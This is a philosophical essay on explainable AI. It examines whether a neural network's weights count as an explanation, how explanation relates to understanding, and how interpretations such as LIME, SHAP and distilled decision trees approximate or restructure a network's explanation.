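- **Facts:** This computer was working properly, its program adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and x was −3.
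- **Mathematics:** ReLU(−3) + ReLU(3) = 3.
- **Explanandum:** The computer returned 3.

The weights are now among the particular facts, which need not be general. The law may be close to true by definition, since "working properly" largely means returning the right result. A more careful version would have to describe the physics of the chip. But if a law of this kind is available, the DN model does apply to networks, although the weights do not play the role that Erasmus and colleagues give them.

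Páez also objects that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers. Many different sets of weights produce the same outputs, so we could never know whether an explanation that cites particular weights is true. This is correct for a customer who sees only the outputs, but anyone who has the network can read its weights directly.

A better objection is that the DN model explains single events, while people often want an explanation of a whole network. Páez points out that Hempel and Oppenheim did not extend their theory to the explanation of laws, which they said presented "peculiar problems for which we can offer no solution at present".

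The backward deduction from network A's output of 3 to its input of −3 fits the DN model about as well as the deduction above, yet it does not explain the input. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge the standard complaints that the model allows irrelevant premises and backward explanations. They grant that Woodward's theory, on which an explanation shows how the explanandum would change if other things changed, may help, but they decline to adopt it because it includes pragmatic elements, such as a preference for explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying". However, the objection to explaining the −3 by the 3 does not depend on how satisfying the explanation is. Fitting the DN model is therefore weak evidence that a list of weights is an explanation, and the case for the list has to rest more on the weights having helped to produce the output.

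### Explanations with low probability

Hempel wanted the explanans of an IS explanation to make the explanandum highly probable. Erasmus and colleagues at first require only that it make the explanandum more probable. A BRCA1 mutation, for example, could not explain a patient's breast cancer if it made breast cancer less likely. But when they defend the indefeasibility thesis, they say that further facts may leave the explanandum improbable, and that this makes the explanation less "successful" or "good" without making the explanandum less explainable. These two claims conflict whenever the further facts leave the explanandum no more probable than it was to begin with.

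A study of other breast-density networks shows how a single fact can change the probability. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, trained a network on images from Hologic machines. They measured how well it separated dense from non-dense breasts by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen dense case above a randomly chosen non-dense one. Guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.98 on new Hologic images but only 0.56 on images from General Electric machines.

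Suppose this network has rated a particular dense case above a particular non-dense one, and someone explains this by saying that it was trained on Hologic images and that such networks rank about 98% of pairs correctly. This is a reasonable IS explanation. When Hickman and colleagues trained five more networks on separate sets of Hologic images, all five scored between 0.974 and 0.982. This suggests a statistical regularity about networks trained this way, which answers Páez's complaint that he cannot see how details of training could become statistical laws.

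Now we learn that both images came from General Electric machines. The probability falls to 0.56, which no longer meets Hempel's condition for an explanation. Leaving out the machines wouldn't help, because Hempel also required a statistical explanation to take into account all relevant knowledge. The explanation barely meets the weaker condition, since 0.56 is still better than guessing, but some further fact could lower the probability to 0.5 or below.

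The new fact undermines the explanation because of its content, though, not its complexity. "The images came from General Electric machines" is a short sentence, whereas a thousand additional premises would have done no harm if they had left the probability at 0.98. So the thesis is true if it means that complexity alone never disqualifies an IS explanation, but false if it means that one can add any true and relevant premise and still have an explanation.

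Erasmus and colleagues could also drop the condition on probability altogether, as some philosophers have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* describe a theory of probabilistic causality on which the quality of an explanation does not depend on whether the probability is high. On this theory, if a radioactive source happens to decay and triggers the release of a gas, the presence of the source helps explain the release even if the decay was very improbable. Adopting this theory would allow low-probability explanations, but it would mean replacing Hempel's model.

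### Causes or calculations?

Páez regards the causal mechanical (CM) and new mechanist (NM) explanations as only analogies. The causal processes in Salmon's theory are physical, whereas network units exchange numbers. The chip does contain real causes, but different runs of the same program can use different physical parts, and Páez sees no way to match events in the chip to operations in the hidden layers.

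Although weights and activations are not physical objects, running a network is a physical process, and interventions on it have effects. When a researcher silences network A's negative-side unit and the output for −3 changes from 3 to 0, it seems natural to say that silencing the unit caused the change, whichever transistors were involved. Salmon's theory was made for interactions like particle collisions and does not obviously cover causes described at this level. Páez thinks a theory like Woodward's would have suited Erasmus and colleagues better, because it does not depend on physical laws or mechanisms.

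### A fifth model

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya accepts that the thesis holds on all four models but argues that it fails on a fifth, Kitcher's **unificationist** model. On this model, science explains by deriving descriptions of many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, can be used to derive the motions of the planets, the tides and cannonballs. But a description of the mammogram classifier needs an enormous number of premises and yields conclusions only about mammograms. Adding premises without adding conclusions makes a set of arguments less unifying, so complexity does count against an explanation on this model.

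Erasmus and Brunet concede that a long description of a network may unify very little, but maintain that a derivation from a less unified set is still an explanation. They also look for unification across AI research as a whole. Many systems learn by the same methods, and the same ResNet-18 design can sort ordinary photographs into over 1,000 categories or mammograms into four.

The second point is fair, but it shows only that general facts about networks can unify our beliefs, and the classifier's own weights are not general facts. The first point would make Kitcher's model much less useful. Kitcher wanted to rule out explaining a flagpole's height by the length of its shadow, on the grounds that this argument does not belong to the set that *best* unifies our beliefs. If arguments from less unified sets also count as explanations, the shadow's length does explain the flagpole's height.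 Prasetya seems right that the thesis fails on this model, although one can reject the model.

Both sides accept Prasetya's suggestion that the question "Are AI systems explainable?" is too ambiguous, and that people should ask in what sense the systems are explainable.

### Is this too cheap?

If a list of weights is an explanation, anyone who has a network's file can already explain everything the network does. Beisbart and Räz call the resulting distinction between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative". They point out that computer scientists strive for explainability, which suggests that it is not trivial. This is a good argument about how people use the word, but it would not persuade Erasmus and colleagues, who think computer scientists are really striving for understanding and have given it the wrong name.

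The practical worry is harder to dismiss. Suppose a law requires hospitals to use explainable systems, and a patient asks why the network rated her tissue as dense. If the hospital sends her 11 million numbers and her pixel values, it has given her an explanation under this definition. Any program with known code and known inputs would pass the same test, so the requirement would not distinguish good systems from bad ones.

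Erasmus and colleagues expect readers to object that the thesis forces them to accept many bad explanations. They reply that this is partly a consequence of doing science, where many explanations turn out to be poor. They also would not leave the patient with only the numbers. They want people to demand that networks be *interpretable*, meaning that someone can turn an explanation into one that is easier to understand. Anyone who adopts their vocabulary therefore has to ask for interpretability where people usually ask for explainability. A legislator who did not know about this change could easily write a law that demands explainability and so requires nothing, because on their account networks are already explainable.

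### Explanations and their audiences

Philosophers with a pragmatic view of explanation would say the patient has received no explanation. Van Fraassen and Achinstein hold that an account of explanation is incomplete if it leaves out the context in which someone asks for an explanation. Potochnik adds that an explanation should have the right relationship to its audience.

Context matters partly because people can use the same words to ask different questions. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, uses the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", a good answer might be that nobody else was there. If it is on "apple", a good answer might be that there was also pie but Adam was on a diet. Likewise, the patient may want to know why the network rated her tissue "dense" rather than "heterogeneous", or why it rated her tissue "dense" this year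 but not last year. The complete list of weights is the same in both cases and does not identify what made the difference in either.

One of Erasmus and colleagues' three replies is that they can accommodate context without building it into the definition, since people can choose whichever model suits their purpose. This only partly helps, because the patient's two questions could both call for a DN explanation and differ in their explanandum. A better reply would be that each question has its own explanandum, and that once the explanandum is fixed, whether something explains it doesn't depend on who is asking.

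They also argue that pragmatists accept the basic structure of explanandum, explanans and connecting process, and only add to it. A pragmatist could therefore adopt their account of interpretation with some extra concepts. This makes their account convenient, but it gives pragmatists no reason to give up the additions.

The reply they consider most important is that explanation and understanding are different. Most recent theories of understanding, they say, require a person both to have an explanation and to meet some further condition, such as grasping it. If so, anyone who understands something can explain it, but an explanation that nobody understands may still be an explanation. Ordinary usage offers some support for this, since we would say that a physics textbook explains the tides even if its owner cannot read the language it is written in.

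But a pragmatist need not be making that faulty inference. Potochnik, for instance, holds that the audience is part of what makes something an explanation, and a pragmatist could say that the textbook explains the tides because it suits its intended readers. A list of 11 million numbers suits no reader in that way. The reply shows that one can consistently separate explanation from understanding, as Erasmus and colleagues' terminology requires, but not that pragmatists are wrong to keep them together. Räz takes a middle position, on which explanations may depend to some extent on context and audience, but facts still constrain them.

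### Explanations as things and as texts

On the **ontic** conception, explanations are things in the world that people may or may not discover, and they don't depend on an audience or on anyone writing them down. For example, the heat that expands the glass of a thermometer is itself the explanation of the mercury's drop. Craver, who defends this view, says that explanations in this sense "just are" and are not right or wrong, or good or bad.

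This would make the indefeasibility thesis trivially true, because networks have causes and parts, and so their outputs would have explanations whether or not anyone knew them. Erasmus and colleagues reject this defense because it has nothing to do with what people want when they call for explainable AI. Someone who asks for an explanation of a diagnosis would not be satisfied to hear that one exists. They focus on what Craver calls "explanatory texts", the accounts that scientists give. They agree with Craver that a text is an explanation if it accurately describes the world in one of the ways that the four models allow, and that it need not produce understanding.

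Páez uses the same distinction against them. Páez says the claim that opaque systems are explainable is trivial on the ontic conception, and false if it means that a true explanatory text is always available. The argument that it is false relies mainly on the claim that nobody can check the hidden weights, so it does not apply to people who have the network, because a true text is available to them.

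In *Reply to Wright & van Eck*, Sheredos suggests that philosophers can keep this kind of debate from becoming merely verbal by first making clear what they mean by "explanation", without ruling out any sense in advance, and then working out the norms for success in explaining. By that standard, the text conception is more useful here, because a text can be false or leave out the step that someone needed to know about.

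For neural networks, however, explanatory texts are almost as easy to obtain as explanations in the ontic sense. Biologists needed decades of experiments to write a true account of protein synthesis, but the file of weights used to run a neural network is, on this view, already most of the text that explains it, before anyone has investigated the network.

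## Understanding: what it takes beyond having an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues count a list of 11 million weights as an explanation of why a network rated a mammogram as dense, but agree that hardly anyone could understand it. Anyone who separates explanation from understanding needs to say what understanding adds. Erasmus and colleagues rely on two requirements that they find in most recent theories, rather than offering a theory of their own. To understand something, a person must have an explanation of it and meet some further condition. Philosophers disagree about the further condition, and some deny that understanding requires an explanation at all.

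### Grasping an explanation

According to the philosopher Henk de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that is consistent, fits the evidence and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". Anyone who knows what network A's two units do can see immediately that the output is never negative, and that x and −x give the same result. But nobody can tell just by looking at the mammogram network's weights how the rating would change if the image were slightly brighter.

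Intelligibility in this sense depends on the scientist's skills and changes over time. Páez cites de Regt's example of gravity. In the seventeenth century, the accepted view was that mechanics is intelligible only if it describes bodies pushing on each other. After Newton's theory succeeded, action at a distance became the standard example of intelligibility.

Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa call the further condition *grasping*. Strevens thinks people understand something if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it, and that grasping is a psychological state. Khalifa thinks grasping resembles scientific knowledge, and that people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they grasp its "explanatory nexus" (the correct explanations of it and how they are related).

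De Regt denies that understanding is just knowledge. A student might know that rising CO2 causes global warming but not understand the warming, because she has no idea how CO2 warms anything. Khalifa could reply that she has grasped a small part of the nexus and therefore understands global warming slightly. Neural networks are a harder case for Khalifa. A person who memorised all 11 million weights would know every premise of the explanation and still couldn't say how a brighter image would change the output. This seems to favour de Regt, unless we count each such consequence as one more thing to know.

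A proof too long for anyone to survey is a useful test of whether understanding takes more than having an explanation. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 2005, Georges Gonthier produced a computer-checked proof, which Erasmus and colleagues mention as a deduction that people may be unable to hold in mind. Its plan is fairly simple. A smallest map that needed five colours would contain at least one of a list of arrangements of regions. But any map that needs five colours and contains one of these arrangements can be turned into a smaller map that also needs five, so there is no smallest one. The computer was necessary because the list has hundreds of entries.

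Mathematicians who know the plan of the proof partly understand why the theorem is true. They can see, without checking a single case, why it must hold if all the cases work out. They know from the computer's result that the cases do work out, but they don't see why, so on that part they are in the same position as the student who knows about CO2. A theory of understanding should therefore allow for degrees, as Khalifa's does. Requiring a grasp of the whole deduction seems too strict, because then nobody would understand why the theorem is true.

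Daniel Wilkenfeld, another philosopher, connects understanding with compression. On his view, people understand something if they have a compact representation of it that they can use in their heads to generate the information they need. "Drop the sign" is a good example of such a representation, since three words replace an endless table of network A's inputs and outputs.

But compression doesn't always produce understanding. If we recorded network A's outputs for a million inputs and zipped the table, the file would be much smaller and software could restore every entry, but a person reading the zip file itself would see gibberish. Wilkenfeld can exclude the zip file because nobody can use it in their head. His account relies heavily on that condition, though, and it is close to de Regt's requirement that scientists be able to see consequences without calculating.

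It is also hard to account for the direction of explanation in terms of compression. We can compress a table of flagpole heights and shadow lengths, all measured with the sun at the same angle, by keeping the heights and calculating the shadows, or by keeping the shadows and calculating the heights. Both methods save the same amount of space. But the heights explain the shadows, not the other way round, so someone could have a perfect compressed version of the table without understanding why any shadow is as long as it is.

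De Regt's and Wilkenfeld's accounts both require a person to be able to *do* something. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) recommend that research on explainable AI also define understanding in terms of human abilities. One advantage is that researchers can test abilities, whereas people often feel they understand things they don't.

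### Understanding without an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues write that "you just cannot understand things you cannot explain". The philosopher of science Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who sorted the meanings of interpretability) argued that people can understand things they cannot explain. People learn about causes from explanations, but also from observation, experiment and manipulation, and some of what they learn in these other ways stays tacit.

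Lipton's best-known example is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Seen from Earth, a planet such as Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards across the sky. Someone who watches an orrery can understand why this happens, perhaps better than from a written account, without being able to put it into words. Similarly, a person who adjusts a machine's levers and watches what happens begins to understand the machine. Lipton also thought that analogies could provide understanding, as when Darwin compared natural selection to the breeding of domestic animals.

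One could reply that the person watching the orrery has an explanation but can't state it. Anyone who thinks explanations are things in the world can make this reply. It is harder for Erasmus and colleagues to make, because by explanations they mean explanatory texts. They do allow diagrams of mechanisms, and an orrery is arguably a moving diagram. But the person with the levers has neither a text nor a diagram, only a feel for the machine.

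Lipton therefore seems to be right that the premise is false if an explanation has to be a text. Erasmus and colleagues can still keep their main claim, that people can have explanations they do not understand, because it would be true even if people could also understand things they cannot explain. But they can no longer assume that understanding a network always starts from an explanation of it.

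In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez draws the more radical conclusion that the field should aim at understanding instead of explanation. One of Páez's three reasons is that explanations have to be true, and Páez thinks true explanations of a deep network's decisions are out of reach. The second claim is again plausible only for people who do not have the network.

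The other reasons don't depend on access to the network. Physics students can learn to master the best explanations in their field, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist in order to use a program, so they need explanations that suit what they already know. Trust also depends on what a person stands to lose, as well as on accuracy and a clear explanation, so two people with the same information may reasonably differ about whether to rely on a network.

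In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes the name "understandable AI" and treats understanding as success in using a system. People show that they understand a system by predicting what it will do, saying what it would have done with a different input, fixing it, or even gaming it. Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that tested two such abilities. Participants who saw the rules behind a system's advice got better at identifying the factor that had decided a particular case, but not at predicting the advice in new cases. By Páez's standard, they understood the system only partly.

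The danger of this approach is that people can succeed by rote. A loan applicant might discover that a certain job title always gets applications approved, and game the system without knowing why the title works. Páez had earlier written that people who change a model's inputs and watch its outputs form generalisations with "a very weak inductive base", and that understanding one decision requires some understanding of the whole model. By this standard, the applicant doesn't understand the approval. That is hard to reconcile with counting gaming as a sign of understanding, unless we test people on a wide range of tasks.

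Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, also defines the field's other terms by understanding. A model is interpretable, or transparent, to people who can understand it well enough. It is explainable to people if it comes with a post hoc method whose output enables them to understand its decisions. Giving a patient the mammogram network's weights would not make it explainable to them in this sense. A slightly odd consequence is that network A is interpretable to anyone who has followed the arithmetic but is not explainable, because nobody has supplied a post hoc method for it.

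Páez, like Erasmus and colleagues, would probably ask a hospital for something that helps the patient understand her rating. They disagree about whether the hospital already has an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues think it does, and that it needs to make that explanation easier to understand. Páez thinks it has no explanation and may never need one. He compares the aids it could use to a subway map, which gets the distances wrong but shows the right lines, stations and intersections.

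### Can a false model help?

A subway map is false but useful, and Páez thinks the same is true of many of the simple models researchers use to make sense of complex ones. Rudin thinks such models are dangerous because they are false: "Explanations must be wrong." If a simple model always gave the same outputs as the black box it explains, people could use the simple model instead. So if the black box is worth keeping, the simple model must misdescribe it somewhere.

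Rudin adds that if the second model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. People who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any one of them, and so have no good reason to trust the black box.

Even perfect agreement on outputs wouldn't be enough, because the second model might reach them differently. Rudin gives the example of a program that predicts whether people will be arrested again from their age and criminal history, but not their race. Because both factors are correlated with race in the data, a second model could predict the program's outputs fairly well from race, and "explain" that the program predicts that someone will be arrested because they are black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, the program that US courts use. ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on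 race and concluded that COMPAS did too, although COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

Fleisher calls this kind of argument the rationalization objection, and states it roughly as follows:

1. Post hoc models do not compute the same function as the black box.
2. They don't match its outputs perfectly.
3. A model that falls short in both of these ways probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
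4. So post hoc models do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts that post hoc models fall short in both ways but argues that they can still provide understanding, as many good scientific models do despite the same shortcomings. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by assuming that its molecules take up negligible space and never attract one another, which isn't true of any real gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for this and is more accurate, but students still learn something about real gases from the simpler law.

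Biologists go further from the truth when they explain why vampire bats feed other bats that have failed to find blood. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. This leaves out sex and chance, which do affect real bats, and so makes it easier to see how sharing benefits a bat in the long run if others return the favour.

Fleisher argues that such deliberate falsehoods, or **idealisations**, help in three ways. They make a model simple enough to use. They can show that a factor makes no important difference, as when the gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero. They can also leave out factors that do make a difference so that one causal pattern is easier to see, as in the bat model.

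The post hoc method LIME seems to have the same benefits. To explain why a bank's network rejected a loan application, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, with a higher income or a smaller debt, for example. It gets the network's decision on each copy and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model leaves out or gives little weight to features that hardly affected the decision near this application. It also does not cover enormous changes that the applicant could not make anyway.

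### When the reply works

For Fleisher, a simple, false post hoc model is an idealisation only if it meets the standards that scientists apply to their own models, such as agreeing with the evidence and making good predictions. People also need to know where the model stops working. Chemists, for example, know roughly when the gas law fails, so it doesn't mislead them in those cases.

Network A shows how much this matters. Suppose we use a method like LIME to explain its output for x = −3, and sample only negative inputs. The best-fitting line is output = −x. This line is wrong for every positive number and contains no hidden units, but it correctly implies that lowering x a little would raise the output. If we instead explain the output for x = 0 and sample evenly between −1 and 1, the best-fitting line is flat, with an output of 0.5 for every x. This line implies that x makes no difference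 to the output, which in fact depends only on x.

Both lines are simple and false of network A as a whole, but the flat line provides no understanding of it. Comparing the lines with the network reveals the problem, since the flat line is wrong by up to 0.5 when the true outputs range only from 0 to 1. According to Fleisher, LIME warns its user when it can't find a reasonably faithful model. Rudin is right that the second model must be wrong somewhere, but it matters a great deal where it is wrong and whether the user can find out.

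What the model is wrong about also matters. Páez discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Someone who believes that vandals burned down their house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down. But an engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate a collapsed bridge can understand the collapse, even though that physics is strictly false. The engineer's theory is close enough to the truth about what made the bridge fall, while the homeowner is wrong about the cause itself.

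If Rudin is right about COMPAS, ProPublica's linear model is like the story about the vandals. Fleisher follows the view that one thing causes another if changing the first, while keeping other relevant factors the same, changes the second. If COMPAS does not use race, changing only a defendant's race would leave the score unchanged, so the linear model is wrong about whether race affects the score, which is what it was supposed to reveal. Calling the model an idealisation would not excuse this mistake. LIME is less likely to make it, because it changes the network's own inputs instead of looking for correlations among past decisions.

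Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP, another method of rating the importance of inputs, can disagree about which feature mattered most in the same decision, and that successful uses of such methods may be rare at the moment. I think this makes Rudin's practical advice easier to defend than her slogan. The falsity of post hoc models doesn't show that they are useless, but a judge who receives one still has to find out whether it is good. Researchers who can run the black box can test this as often as they like, but defendants who face a secret program can't.

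Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also denies that false explanations must be useless, since scientists have long relied on idealisations. The paper tries to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations. It may be that a falsehood never provides understanding, and that the gas law helps only because it is *true* that molecular attraction often matters little. Even then, a post hoc model would help to the extent that it gets something right about the original, so Rudin's argument would still fail.

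### Understanding the world through a network

Scientists often use a network to understand something other than the network itself, such as a disease. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that **link uncertainty**, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, is what mainly limits their understanding, rather than the network's complexity.

Sullivan begins with a very simple model before turning to neural networks. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how neighbourhoods become segregated, and placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board was segregated, even though the rule let a coin stay where only 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind.

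Anyone can understand Schelling's model completely, but on its own it shows only how segregation *could* arise. To learn why a real city is segregated, we need evidence that people there move for the reason the model assumes and not because of, say, institutional racism. Such evidence came many years later, and it was limited.

Conversely, scientists can learn from a model without knowing everything about how it works. A climate model may need to compute factorials (such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and climate scientists do not need to know which of the possible methods the program uses. Beisbart and Räz report that Sullivan makes the same point about neural networks, arguing that a network trained to identify melanoma can improve scientists' understanding of melanoma despite its opacity, provided that link uncertainty is low.

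The breast-density network that Hickman and colleagues trained on Hologic images partly supports Sullivan. Testing it on a wider range of images showed that it did badly on those from General Electric machines, which reading its weights alone would not have revealed.

But the factorial example is an easier case than most neural networks. Climate scientists know *what* that part of the program computes, but not how. With a neural network, people often don't know what the parts compute or which properties of an image the network responds to. This makes it hard to say which link to the world needs evidence. If the Hologic network responded to some peculiarity of Hologic images, we would want to know which one, and looking inside the network might be the best way to find out. So evidence about the link matters, but this doesn't show that understanding the network is unnecessary. Beisbart and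 Räz mention the opposing view, which they trace to de Regt and Dieks, that people need intelligible means to understand anything. On this view, an opaque network that correctly detects cancer may teach scientists nothing about tumours.

Sullivan later qualified the claim in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, arguing that scientists need both stronger evidence for the link and a more transparent model when a mistaken conclusion would do more harm.

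In the most recent reply, *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) argues that Sullivan's comparison with Schelling's checkerboard is misleading. Schelling invented his rules, so their link to real cities was in doubt from the start, whereas a network is already linked to the world because it learns from data about it. According to Jensen, scientists are instead uncertain about what causes the patterns that the network has found. Jensen calls this **mechanism uncertainty** and compares networks to phenomenological models, which describe patterns in the data without explaining what produces them. Boyle, for example, discovered that a gas's pressure rises as its volume shrinks, but physicists only later explained this by the motion of molecules.

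This disagreement is partly about words, because Sullivan's definition of the link already includes evidence that the causes or dependencies in the model also operate in the world. But Jensen's distinction is useful because each kind of uncertainty takes different work to reduce. Testing a breast-density network on images from more hospitals would show whether its patterns hold elsewhere. But neither that test nor a complete account of the network's circuits would show what makes some breast tissue dense, because the missing causes are in the body.

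## Interpretation: making an explanation easier to understand

When people can't follow an explanation, such as a list of a network's weights, Erasmus and colleagues recommend **interpretation**, which means turning it into an explanation people can follow. On their theory, people only ever interpret explanations, so interpreting data or a network means interpreting an explanation that involves it.

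Interpretation starts with one explanation, the **interpretandum**, and ends with another that is easier to understand, the **interpretans**. Both are complete explanations, each with its own explanandum, explanans and connection between the two. The **process of interpretation** shows how the interpretans is related to the interpretandum. Without it, we would have no reason to think that understanding the interpretans helps us understand the interpretandum. Something is interpretable if someone can provide an interpretation of it. An explanation that people already understand is trivially interpretable, because it can serve as its own interpretans.

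Network A outputs 3 when x is −3. We might start with a long explanation of this output, consisting of the four weights, the definition of ReLU and the arithmetic. An easier explanation is that the network drops the sign of its input. The process of interpretation is a short proof, based on the roles of the two hidden units, that the weights implement this rule.

### Total and partial interpretation

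Replacing the weights with the rule is a **partial** interpretation, because the explanandum stays the same. An interpretation can also keep both the explanandum and the explanans and change only the steps that connect them. A proof of the four-colour theorem that people could follow without a computer would be an example.

A **total** interpretation changes all three parts. Suppose we explain that a variable v is relevant to how a network classifies breast tissue. If we look into how the system was set up and learn that v stands for tissue that looks white on a mammogram, we can replace v with "white tissue" throughout. Likewise, if network A is part of a heating system, we could replace "the output was 3 because x was −3" with "the reading was three degrees because the room was three degrees too cold".

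These examples may not have a new explanandum. If v means white tissue, the old and new sentences state the same fact. Erasmus and colleagues are concerned with explanatory texts, so they can count a new sentence as a new explanandum. But then translating an explanation into French is also a total interpretation.

The fact being explained can also change. For example, someone might replace an explanation in terms of how white the tissue looks with one in terms of how dense it is. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear why an explanation of something else would help a person who doesn't understand the original one. They answer that the two explanations must be suitably related, and discuss two such relations, approximation and isomorphism. They say that even a suitable relation can only guide the search for a more understandable explanation, and doesn't guarantee that anyone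 will understand more.

### Local and global interpretation

An interpretation is **local** relative to an explanation if it covers only part of what that explanation covers. Erasmus and colleagues use the example of gravity. Newton's law, together with the planets' masses and distances, explains the attraction between every pair of planets. Seven of the 28 pairs include Earth. If we care only about those seven, we can use a narrower law with Earth's mass built in. This law can be derived from Newton's, but not the other way around.

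They also apply the idea to a network that returns absolute values. For positive inputs, network A's rule reduces to f(x) = x, because the negative-side unit always outputs 0 and we can leave it out. This local explanation is exact for every input it covers, and it is clear which inputs those are.

At the extreme, an explanation covers a single output and can shrink to a list of the inputs that affected it most, such as certain pixels in a mammogram. In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi describe a network that classified pictures of farm animals. It got every training image right but then mislabelled all the horses in a test, because it had come to rely on a small watermark that appeared in all the training pictures of horses and in no others. Highlighting the pixels behind a single "horse" label could have exposed this.

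SHAP, as Watson and Floridi describe it, works much like LIME, and both produce local interpretations. Whether an interpretation is local depends on the explanation we start with. LIME's account of one loan decision is local relative to an explanation of everything the network does. But if we start with the network's weights as an explanation of that one decision, LIME's account is a partial interpretation with the same explanandum.

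Watson and Floridi object that these methods can give unstable results where the network's function bends sharply, so a single run may not be enough. They also object that users can't choose what to compare an output with. By default, both methods explain why an output differs from the average, as if average outputs needed no explanation. But someone with an average credit score may well want to know why it isn't better.

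SHAP can give x a score of zero in Network A, which is odd because the output depends only on x. SHAP divides the difference between an output and the average output among the inputs. If the values of x are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average output is 0.5. When x is 0.5, the output is also 0.5, so there is no difference to assign to x.

### What an approximation can destroy

In an **approximative** interpretation, a simpler function gives outputs similar to the network's. Erasmus and colleagues suggest measuring the similarity by summing the squared differences between the two functions' outputs over all inputs. LIME and SHAP are approximative as well as local, because they use linear models, which rarely match a network exactly even near one input.

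For network A on inputs from −1 to 1, we can work out the best straight line, a + bx, by hand. We square the difference between |x| and a + bx and integrate from −1 to 1. The terms in which b appears unsquared cancel, because positive and negative inputs contribute opposite amounts. This leaves

squared error = 2/3 − 2a + 2a² + (2/3)b²

The error is smallest, at 1/6, when a = 1/2 and b = 0. This is the flat line that a method like LIME can produce at x = 0. The formula shows that any slope, up or down, adds to the error, because it increases the error on one side of zero by more than it reduces it on the other.

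But the slope of network A's output is 1 for every positive input and −1 for every negative one. The flat line's slope of 0 is the average of the two, and it is wrong for both.

The error score gives little warning of this:

| Account of network A for inputs from −1 to 1 | Squared error | Where it is exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Output is x without its sign | 0 | Everywhere |
| Output is x | 4/3 | Zero and every positive input |
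| Output is 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/2 and 1/2 |
| Output is 3/4 if x is below −1/2 or above 1/2, otherwise 1/4 | 1/24 | −3/4, −1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 |

The account "output is x" gives the correct output and slope for half of the inputs, but its squared error is eight times that of the flat line, so someone who chose between them by squared error alone would choose the flat line. The local interpretation avoids this problem by applying "output is x" only where it is true.

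The last row is a small decision tree. Researchers often use decision trees for **global** approximations, which cover everything the network does. In **distillation**, they generate many inputs, record the network's outputs and train the tree on these pairs. They can generate as much data as they like, and a large enough tree can approximate the network as closely as they want. The small tree correctly shows that the output is larger at both ends of the range than in the middle, which no straight line can show.

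More accurate trees are larger. If each end point gives one fixed answer, a tree needs 99 end points to stay within 0.01 of network A over this range. Erasmus and colleagues report that distilling useful networks tends to produce very large trees, and that limiting a tree's size makes it less accurate. So people face a trade-off between accuracy and understanding when they interpret the network, even if they didn't face one when they chose it.

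The severity of the trade-off depends on what the simpler model may contain. If each end point can hold a formula, the model needs only two end points, one that returns −x when x is negative and one that returns x otherwise.

### Approximation and isomorphism

As a distilled tree becomes more accurate, it stops being a simplification. Its remaining advantage is that people may find trees more familiar than networks. Erasmus and colleagues say that at this point we have "in a way, gone beyond approximation into interpretation by isomorphism".

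In an **isomorphic** interpretation, the interpretans has the same structure as the interpretandum but a more familiar form. The idea is sensible, since someone can understand a sentence in English but not its equivalent in another language.

The tree with 99 end points closely approximates network A, but the two are not isomorphic. In mathematics, an isomorphism is a reversible one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, and the tree has no part that corresponds to the negative-side unit. Its outputs also rise and fall in steps, whereas network A's change smoothly on each side of zero. The approximation holds only over a limited range. When x is 1,000, network A returns 1,000 and the tree returns 0.99.

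Even networks with identical outputs may not be isomorphic. The network that computes 2 × ReLU(x) − x always gives the same output as network A, but has one hidden unit instead of two. By contrast, if we double the weight into one of network A's hidden units and halve the weight out of it, every part of the old network has a counterpart in the new one. It would be clearer to keep "isomorphic" for cases like this, and to call the tree a close approximation and the one-unit network equivalent in its outputs.

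The difference matters when we want to know what happens inside the network. Under this theory, an account of a network's circuits is also an interpretation, and we want its parts to correspond to something in the network. We could not use the tree or the one-unit network to predict what happens when someone silences network A's negative-side unit.

### More understandable to whom?

Erasmus and colleagues do not specify in their theory what makes one explanation more understandable than another. They leave that to psychology and the social sciences, and accept that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded before deciding what provides understanding.

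This division of labour is reasonable. They worry that people who assume only simple or linear models are understandable will end up demanding simple and possibly weak systems. Their theory allows a complicated interpretans, as long as its intended reader finds it easier to understand than the original explanation.

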